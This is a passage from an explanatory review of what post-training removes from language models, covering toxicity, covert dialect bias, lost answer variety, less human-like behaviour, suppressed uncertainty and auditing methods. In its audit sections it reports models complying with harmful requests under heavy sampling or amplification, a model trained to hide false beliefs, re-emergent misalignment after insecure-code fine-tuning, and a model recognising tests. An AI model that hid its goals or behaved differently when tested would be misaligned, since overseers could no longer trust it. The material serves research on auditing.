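*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* attributes the improvement mainly to the drop in the toxic neurons' activations. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained all four with DPO on the same kind of pairs.

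Their main method was activation patching. They set the activations of certain neurons in the original model to the average values those neurons had after DPO, and left the weights unchanged. If the toxic neurons were responsible for the fall in toxicity, patching them should have reproduced most of it.

In GPT-2, patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced only 24 per cent of the fall. The share was 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3.1 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. Yang and colleagues also tried a narrower set of neurons whose value vectors plainly promoted toxic words, counting sexual words as well as curses and slurs. These neurons accounted for 2 per cent of the fall or less in the three newer models.

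Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, while the rest pushed it more. The improvement was the net result. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups.

| Direction of value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | Change during DPO |
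|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Added toxicity | Activation fell |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Reduced toxicity | Activation became more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Reduced toxicity | Activation rose |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Added toxicity | Activation rose |

Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons of the kind in the top row. In the three newer models, each row accounted for between 20 and 30 per cent of the helpful neurons. In GPT-2, the top row accounted for only 7 per cent and the bottom row for 51 per cent.

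Yang and colleagues then patched the groups one after another and measured average toxicity at each step.

| Change to the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Patch "towards, positive" | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also patch "away, negative" | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also patch "towards, negative" | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
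| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, probably because it left out the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity. It reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94 per cent in Gemma. Patching the groups in a different order might have divided the effect differently, so the steps don't cleanly measure each group's importance. Yang and colleagues also chose these neurons because DPO had moved them away from toxicity, so patching them was likely to have some effect.

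In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by not using the DPO-trained models. They adjusted the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent, in whichever direction the theory predicted would reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate.

The choice of classifier can also affect the toxicity score. GPT-2's starting score on the same set of prompts was 0.545 in Yang and colleagues' study, which used Detoxify, and 0.453 in Lee and colleagues' earlier study, which used Perspective.

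Both studies simplify toxicity to a single direction in the residual stream. When Yang and colleagues split it into several directions in GPT-2, some neurons reduced one kind of toxicity and increased another. The experiments also cover only small models trained on pairs about toxicity alone. Neither study tested whether full post-training, which has many aims, works the same way.

The two studies agree that DPO suppressed toxic output without erasing the ability to produce it, so the toxicity can return. Yang and colleagues describe that ability as only thinly masked. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise reports that probes could still detect toxicity inside models after training, even when the training was designed to make the probes fail.

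### Open and hidden stereotypes

A model can also stop stating a prejudice and still act on it. Ouyang and colleagues found no reduction in bias when they tested InstructGPT on pairs of sentences that differ in the group they describe. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt names a group, from covert ones, which appear when only a person's way of writing suggests the group.

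Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The model reads one version and then completes a sentence about what someone who says this tends to be like. The researchers compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two versions. They also tested unpaired tweets and found much the same pattern.

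"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" compares GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The paper rates the adjectives that each model most associated with African Americans from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used African American English without naming the group, the average was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which was not a statistically significant difference.

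Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was the defendant's statement, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who spoke standard English. These figures are averages across several models, most of which had no training on human feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training.

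OpenAI keeps the training data for both GPT models private, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) avoids some of that uncertainty by following two small Llama models through their alignment training. Explicit bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment made implicit bias stronger in their tests. When a prompt was ambiguous, they found that aligned models represented race less clearly in their early layers, and they suggest that the models' safeguards therefore failed to respond. Strengthening the models' representation of race reduced implicit bias. Researchers broadly agree that alignment reduces overt bias more than covert bias, but disagree about whether it leaves covert bias unchanged or makes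 it worse.

Refusals show a similar split. Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from post-trained Gemma and Qwen models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests written in African American English. Their answers to those requests were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The dialect prompts began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so some of the difference may reflect a very casual tone rather than dialect.

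Covert stereotypes can sound positive. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect drew on stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing but described them in extremely positive terms. A toxicity classifier would probably miss this kind of bias.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, give reason to doubt that overt bias has largely gone. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the dialect versions as less articulate, and the gaps usually grew when a model saw both versions at once. Naming the dialect in these side-by-side comparisons increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group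 brought out favourable stereotypes, but they asked about African Americans in general, without showing the model a tweet. A model may have learned to describe a named group favourably without learning to judge its members' writing fairly.

The training data may be one cause. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. An auditor would have to notice that such examples are missing, since no record in the data would look prejudiced. Kondapally and colleagues added such examples by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it compared them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for the other eight.

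## What else is lost: variety, human-like behaviour and expressed doubt

Developers want toxic answers to become rare, but post-training also makes many harmless answers rare. In the worked example about the bad poem, the harmless blunt comment lost almost four-fifths of its share. In tests of real models, researchers have found that post-trained models give less varied answers than base models and predict human behaviour slightly less well. Some also repeat an answer so consistently that the repetition doesn't help show whether it is right.

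### Measuring variety in Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who in April published a comparison of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. They compared the base model, three successive checkpoints from each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers gave all 13 the same 15 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving school maths problems, writing code, telling stories and discussing contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times.

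Their main measure compares the meanings of those 16 answers. A small language model called Sentence-BERT converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point in exactly the same direction and close to 1 if the answers have little in common. The variety score is the average distance over all 120 pairs of answers. For example, three answers, two of them near-paraphrases, might have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, giving a score of 0.4.

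The base model averaged 0.32 across the 15 tasks, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. A related measure converts the distances into an effective number of different answers. By that count, the base model gave about 3.4 different answers in 16 attempts, and the finished models gave about 1.8.

On story prompts, a score for the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who compared only the stories' vocabulary would conclude that post-training had made them more varied.

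The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so the results describe only final answers, and the reasoning behind them may still vary. They also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likelier tokens. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, which would probably have made its answers even more varied and the measured loss of variety larger.

### Which stage loses the variety

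The Think and Instruct lines went through the same three kinds of training in the same order but lost variety at different points. The table gives each change as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

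Earlier research had mostly attributed the loss of variety to a particular method, such as DPO or SFT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the method alone can't explain why the same sequence had such different effects, and they point to the data. During SFT, the Think line learned mainly from two similar teacher models, which narrowed its range of answers, whereas the Instruct line's examples came from more sources. On this account, DPO reduced the Think line's variety only slightly because little remained after SFT.

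If that is right, an auditor could read any number of the Think records without finding a faulty one. The loss would come from how few authors wrote them, which the auditor could learn only from a record of where the answers came from.

However, the comparison has a serious confound, because the Instruct line's SFT began from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent of its variety. The Instruct line's 38 per cent loss therefore represents a recovery of about two-fifths of the lost variety. The broader data may have caused this recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be a general effect of retraining a model that has lost its variety. They didn't train two models that differed only in their data, and they list that test as future work.

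The two lines also finished at almost the same level. In their discussion, the researchers conclude that the data influences when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end. This is more cautious than their abstract, where they write that data composition determines the collapse. They expect that raising the final level would require changing the training algorithm.

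The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of their variety, even though Ai2 trained them without a KL penalty. This may be largely because training had changed them so little, rather than because reinforcement learning preserves variety. They got between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K maths problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

The type of reward made some difference. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's variety, while the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88 per cent.

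### Whether reasoning aloud is the cause

The Think models reason before they answer, which could itself make their answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. On most tasks the answers stayed about as uniform. For questions on contested topics, for example, the final Think model's variety score was 0.091 with reasoning and 0.102 without it, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

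The paper's conclusion that variety didn't recover in any case holds for most of the tasks, but its own detailed results show an exception for summarising. When the Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The quality of the news summaries also fell sharply, so some of the extra variety probably comes from bad summaries.

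### Wrong answers dropped and right answers narrowed

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. Developers want this loss of variety. To separate it from narrowing, which is a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which software can check the answers. They calculated the variety score for all 16 answers and again for only the correct ones. If the first score fell by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, they would attribute 60 per cent of the loss to narrowing and the rest to the removal of errors.

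| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following instructions with checkable limits (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The results therefore support both researchers who regard the loss of variety as harmful and those who regard it as quality control, and the balance depends on the task. The figure for HumanEval probably understates the loss, because Sentence-BERT measures similarity between programs poorly. In a comparison of the structure of correct programs, the Think model's solutions were much more alike than the base model's.

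In mathematics, narrowing can account for a large share of the lost variety even when the loss is small. About half of the base model's answers to GSM8K problems were correct, and those correct answers contained 1.7 different solutions by the effective count. The Think and Instruct models got far more right, and their correct answers to most of the checkable tasks contained between 1.3 and 1.6 different solutions. There was little variety to lose, since every correct solution to a given school maths problem ends in the same number.

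For such problems, the training is meant to make answers consistent. All the models solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the base model could already solve most of them, but not reliably. One way to use its variety is to take the most common of the 16 answers. This raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to roughly 80 per cent, but the Think model scored 93 per cent on its first attempt. The same method added only 0.4 points to the Think model's score, because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

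Variety becomes more useful when two models are equally accurate. On a set of algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49 per cent right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. A similar effect appeared on HumanEval. Think solved 87.7 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2, but with 16 attempts each, Instruct solved 98.2 per cent and Think 95.7.

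Consistency is harmful when a model's usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the most common of several answers made every model less accurate than answering once.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Stories have no correct answer, so the case for post-training here has to rest on quality, and the evidence that it improves quality looks strong. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini compared stories from the finished Olmo 3 models with stories from the base model, and rated the finished models' stories better more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories were rated better only about half the time. No model was both much better than the base model and as varied.

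But the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 out of 16. A judge that compares one story with another can't detect this, because it is never shown the other 15. Post-training helps someone who wants a single bedtime story, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all ask for help with the same assignment may receive 30 competent pieces with much the same content. Karouzos and colleagues also warn that language models have known limitations as judges of creative writing, and GPT-4.1 mini may rate the polished style that its own post-training encouraged more highly.

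Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off in Llama 3 8B in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They took open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, drew ten answers to each, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and scored quality with a reward model.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
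| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The reward model was trained on preferences similar to those developers use in post-training, so it was likely to score the Instruct version higher. The gap in quality is still large.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model has to give up so much variety to reach that quality. They had the base and post-trained models write each answer together, with a simple rule determining which model supplies each word. In one version, the base model supplies the word when it gives no token a high probability, because several continuations are then plausible. Otherwise the post-trained model supplies it. Other versions always leave punctuation or small grammatical words to the post-trained model, which keeps the text coherent.

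Their best rule improved variety and quality jointly by 21.3 per cent over the strongest existing methods that require no further training, and human raters supported the result. Developers can also adjust the threshold to suit the task, allowing more variety for holiday suggestions than for instructions. Some of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, but the method needs the base checkpoint, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models such as Claude.

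### Contested questions and survey opinions

The loss of variety matters more when people disagree about the answer. The Think model lost 78 per cent of its variety on prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that answers from two teacher models can't represent the range of views needed for such questions.

Their measures can't show which views disappeared, because a model could write 16 very different defences of one position, or 16 similar paragraphs that reach opposite conclusions. The researchers also used a classifier to look for contradictions. The Think model's answers to PRISM prompts still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did so less. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the Think model was expressing several viewpoints or merely inconsistent.

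Researchers can use surveys to compare a model's answers with the actual spread of opinion. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, a collection of American opinion polls and the Wellcome Global Monitor, which covers attitudes to science and health. Their score is 100 when the model's percentages for each answer match the public's. The larger the share that would have to move to a different answer to produce a match, and the further it would have to move along the scale, the lower the score.

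In an appendix, they followed OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. At each stage they asked the model to give a percentage for every possible answer. Post-training improved the match with the World Values Survey but worsened it for the other two. They suspect that the training data happens to be closer to the views of that survey's respondents, but they didn't examine the data.

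A simple statistical correction, fitted to real survey results, largely made up for the decline. This could mean that the post-trained model still represents public opinion but expresses it in a distorted way. But some of the missing knowledge may have come from the survey results used to fit the correction.

Other results from Kambhatla and colleagues better indicate that models have information about more disagreement than their answers show. The researchers compared two ways of questioning five post-trained models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B. In one, the model chose an answer to the survey question five times, and the researchers counted its choices. In the other, it gave a percentage for each option.

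| Survey | Average match, counted choices | Average match, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| American opinion polls | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| World Values Survey | 54.3 | 74.6 |

Part of this gap is an artefact, because five choices can only produce percentages in steps of 20. Even so, the results suggest that variety is suppressed rather than erased. A model that gives nearly the same opinion every time can often describe how opinions vary if asked for percentages. A pollster could use that ability, but an ordinary user who asks once will see only the favoured opinion.

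### Predicting what people do

Psychologists and social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants, and for this they need a model that reproduces people's mistakes as well as their sensible choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well models do this, using transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people.

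In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed E for a real English word or R for an invented one. One person correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also pressed R for "seaplane". The model reads the transcript up to that point and gives each key a probability. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the key the person pressed, so a lower score is better. A model that gave the mistake a 20 per cent chance would score 1.6, and one that gave it 1 per cent would score 4.6. A model that always gives the right answer a very high probability therefore scores badly when people make mistakes.

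Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, using participants held out for testing. The base model did better in almost every pair. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two sets of scores divided by their typical spread), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so post-training made the models consistently but only slightly worse. The gaps were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

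In the Qwen family, the average gap for instruction-following models has grown with each generation.

| Generation | Gap between base and post-trained models (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period. The widening gap therefore shows that the newest post-trained models trail their own base models by more than earlier ones did, but it doesn't prove that they are worse at predicting people than those earlier models.

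Post-trained models may behave less like people partly because they concentrate on their favourite answers, while human behaviour is noisy. Binz and colleagues found that the favourite answers also matched people's choices less often than before, so post-training had changed which answers the models favoured. They suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that later training for correct answers overwrites them.

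Results from a model called Centaur support the idea that the training target matters more than post-training itself. Its developers fine-tuned it on transcripts of psychology experiments, and its predictions on new kinds of task improved by an average of 0.28, about twice the size of the losses from ordinary post-training. Giving models a persona had little effect. When the researchers added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, the change ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

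Few people would want a coding assistant or a tax adviser to imitate human error, so for most products this loss is part of the purpose. It is a defect when a psychiatrist practises on a simulated patient, or when a government uses a model to estimate how people will respond to a new policy. Researchers often choose post-trained models for such work because they are easier to use, but these results suggest that a base model would usually work better.

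### Repeated answers and hidden doubt

Variety also lets software detect uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. If a model gives a different year each time for the same battle, its answers are probably unreliable. The method fails if post-training has made the model give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested this in March with the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B. Each model gave ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA. Software put two answers in the same group if they shared at least 40 per cent of their distinct pairs of neighbouring characters. The ten answers formed an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the post-trained model. All ten fell into one group on 1 per cent of questions for the base model and 28.5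 per cent for the post-trained model.

When Liu extended the test of post-trained answers to 790 questions, all the answers to 40 per cent of them fell into a single group. A method based on disagreement gives every answer to those questions a doubt score of zero, so it cannot tell wrong answers from right ones any better than chance. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question three times and gets the same reply each time learns just as little about whether it is true.

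Some of the doubt remains in the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens. On the same questions, using those probabilities raised the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one to 60 per cent, which is still poor. The probabilities were more useful for school maths problems. If software rejected the half of the answers about which the model was least certain, accuracy could rise from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent, but rejecting the longest answers instead raised it further, to 96.0 per cent.

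The fall from 9.26 groups to 3.58 depends heavily on the length of the answers, which Liu limited to 40 tokens. In a smaller test with 50 questions, the post-trained model's answers formed 3.02 groups at that limit and 8.30 at 200 tokens. The grouping method also compares spelling rather than meaning. With a measure closer to meaning, the share of the 790 questions that produced a single group rose from 40 to 79 per cent. Two such measures, from different developers, both found a great deal of repetition in another test, but their counts for individual questions were almost unrelated. Liu treats this as independent confirmation, though it is also a reason to doubt that either measure can identify the questions on which a model really repeats itself.

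The size of the loss also varies between training recipes. On the 200 questions, the average for Tülu 3 fell only from 9.46 groups to 9.31. For Zephyr, it fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, which is about the same drop at each stage. Liu names DPO as the main cause because the number of questions with a single group rose from none to three after SFT and then to eight after DPO, but that last increase is only five questions. Together with the Olmo 3 results, this suggests that no single stage is always responsible.

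None of these tests counted phrases such as "I'm not sure", so they don't show whether post-training makes models express doubt less often in words. Liu came closest by asking a post-trained model whether its own answers were true. The model answered yes for 89.7 per cent of them, but only 41.9 per cent were correct. Liu didn't run this test on the base model, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

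## How removed content can be identified

Researchers can find out what post-training removed by comparing the model before and after training. How closely they can compare the two versions depends on their access. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read the answers. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the data, code and records from the model's development.

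### Sampling answers and scoring them

The simplest method is to give the base model and its later checkpoints the same prompts, draw several answers from each, and score them with a classifier. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models before post-training, after SFT, and after either DPO or classic RLHF. One test measured how often the models agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. Agreement rose from under 40 per cent to more than 80 per cent, with most of the rise at SFT. Toxicity changed too little at any stage to rule out chance.

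Rare outputs need many samples. If each answer has a probability p of being toxic, the chance of seeing at least one toxic answer in n tries is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the worked example about the bad poem, training cut the insult's probability to about 1 in 2,600. An auditor who drew 3,000 answers would have a 68 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 7,800 answers for a 95 per cent chance. Finding no insult is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce one. If 3,000 answers contain no insult, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because a sample of that size would contain none about 5 per cent of the time at that rate. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still plausible after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of answers.

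Estimating how often a rare output occurs takes more answers than finding one example. If 1 in 2,600 answers contains an insult, a sample of 7,800 will contain three insults on average, but three insults would also be consistent with any rate from about 1 in 890 to 1 in 12,600.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They sent five post-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely token, then drew 10,000 answers per request at random.

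| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Larger samples also make it more likely that a classifier will wrongly flag at least one answer to a request. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in every 10,000 would flag an answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's low figure suggests that this classifier makes mistakes much less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But an auditor whose classifier flags three outputs among thousands as toxic still needs to read those three.

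Base models are also hard to compare with fine-tuned ones because they often don't answer the question. In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee reported that Olmo 3 7B, before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5 per cent of the time. Their first comparison suggested that SFT had taught the model several habits, but some of these differences disappeared when they compared only usable answers or started the model's reasoning with "Okay". The same problem can hide a removal, because a base model that seldom stays on task will seldom produce the content, such as insults, that later training suppressed.

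Sampling also finds only what someone thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) attributes this weakness to all human-written evaluations.

### Comparing the probability of a fixed text

An auditor who can read token probabilities can calculate how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear. They write the output, run it through each checkpoint, and multiply the probabilities the model gives to its tokens.

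Suppose an insult is ten tokens long, and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.3 while the post-trained model gives each one 0.1. Post-training then lowers the probability of the whole insult from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 10 billion. An auditor would have to sample about 30 billion answers from the post-trained model to have a good chance of seeing the insult, but can calculate its probability by running the text through the model once.

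Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a Qwen2.5 coding model: the base model, the post-trained model, and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned further on insecure code. Giordani tested each on the same answer, in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The post-trained model gave this answer a much lower probability than the base model did, while the version trained on insecure code gave it a probability close to the base model's. Giordani concludes that the extra training eroded the earlier suppression, so that old behaviour returned.

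The main weakness of this method is that the auditor tests only one of thousands of possible wordings. Post-training also changes a model's tone, length and layout. If it teaches a chatbot to open every answer with a greeting, any text without one becomes less probable, even if it is harmless. A careful auditor would therefore also test harmless texts in the same style, to see whether the probability of the harmful texts fell further.

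In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the base and fine-tuned models over ordinary web pages, so they don't have to choose the text. They compare the models' logits, the scores that are converted into token probabilities. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then find the tokens that appear most often across all the lists. They suggest using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 pages.

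The researchers tried this method on a Llama model that others had earlier trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and then to hide them. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. "Chocolate" was among the most frequent tokens, and the full list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text affects which beliefs the method reveals. The method also requires that the two models divide text into the same tokens.

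Researchers can also exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints and sample from the result. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives this formula for each token's score:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

A larger α amplifies the change more, but too large a value makes the text incoherent. In one test, OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request in all 50,000 tries, both before its reinforcement learning and after the first 5 per cent of it. With amplification, the model complied once in 25 tries at the 5 per cent point. By the end of the training, it complied once in 100 tries without amplification. Goodfire warns that the method makes behaviours look more common than they are, so it is useful for finding behaviours but not for measuring how often they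 occur.

Both methods look for what training made more likely. To look for removed content, an auditor would subtract in the opposite direction, which would highlight words that the base model was more likely to produce than the trained model.

### Comparing what happens inside the model

A fall in an output's probability doesn't show whether training suppressed the content or erased it. Examining the model's internals can help tell which happened. For example, researchers found that GPT-2's toxic neurons were still in place after DPO. To compare checkpoints, a researcher runs the same text through each one, records the internal activity at a chosen layer, and looks for differences.

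Subtracting a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version works well after narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages this difference over the first few tokens of random text. Adding the average to the fine-tuned model's activations makes that model write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues found that this signal weakens when the fine-tuning data also contains ordinary text. Full post-training covers so many subjects that the average may be hard to interpret.

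A more detailed comparison breaks the activity into features, which are patterns that ideally each correspond to one concept, such as a harmful request. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features and then check which ones changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how hard it is to tell whether a feature in the fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning. One remedy is to retrain the autoencoder in stages, introducing the new text and the new model separately. According to a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an earlier tool found the features of a planted behaviour but failed to separate them from many unrelated features that had also changed.

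Developers can use such comparisons throughout training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that Anthropic used them to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise when it was being tested. But access to internals doesn't always reveal more. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method that used a language model to find differences between two models performed about as well as one based on the models' internal features.

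Researchers with access to the weights can also train a model to describe its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one Llama model, each with a known habit, and trained a single add-on that made the variants state their habits. When attached to 56 other models with hidden habits, the add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. However, an automated investigator using it identified the habit only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The add-on was trained to describe what a model does, so it may be less useful for finding what a model has stopped doing.

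### Reading the rejected answers

Preference pairs record which answers labellers rejected, and an auditor can read them without access to the model. The auditor draws a random sample, judges every answer by a fixed standard, and compares the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, to score about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset. It rated 8.6 per cent of the rejected answers and 5.7 per cent of the chosen ones as toxic. Most rejected answers were therefore not rated toxic, while about 5,700 chosen answers were. The researchers suggest that SFT on the chosen answers raises toxicity a little, and that preference training then lowers it because the rejected answers are usually worse.

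In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined the part of the same dataset that Anthropic collected to teach harmlessness. They classified about 4,200 of the chosen conversations by hand. The assistant refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8 per cent of them. It failed to give a proper answer in 44.5 per cent, for example by repeating the question, and the chosen answer was harmful in the other 43.7 per cent. Someone who read only the rejected answers would not learn that the labellers had often chosen between two bad ones.

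When language models write the answers in preference data, the rejected answers may include some that a developer would want to keep. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2's DPO data, in which a pool of 20 models wrote the answers. In some pairs, the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it.

### Linking a change to training examples

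Data attribution starts from a change in behaviour and estimates which training examples contributed most to it. A common technique, the influence function, predicts what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

- **f** is a measure of the behaviour, such as the average log probability of a set of toxic answers.
- **∇f** is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise f fastest.
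- **∇L** is the direction that would most increase the model's error on the training example. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign.
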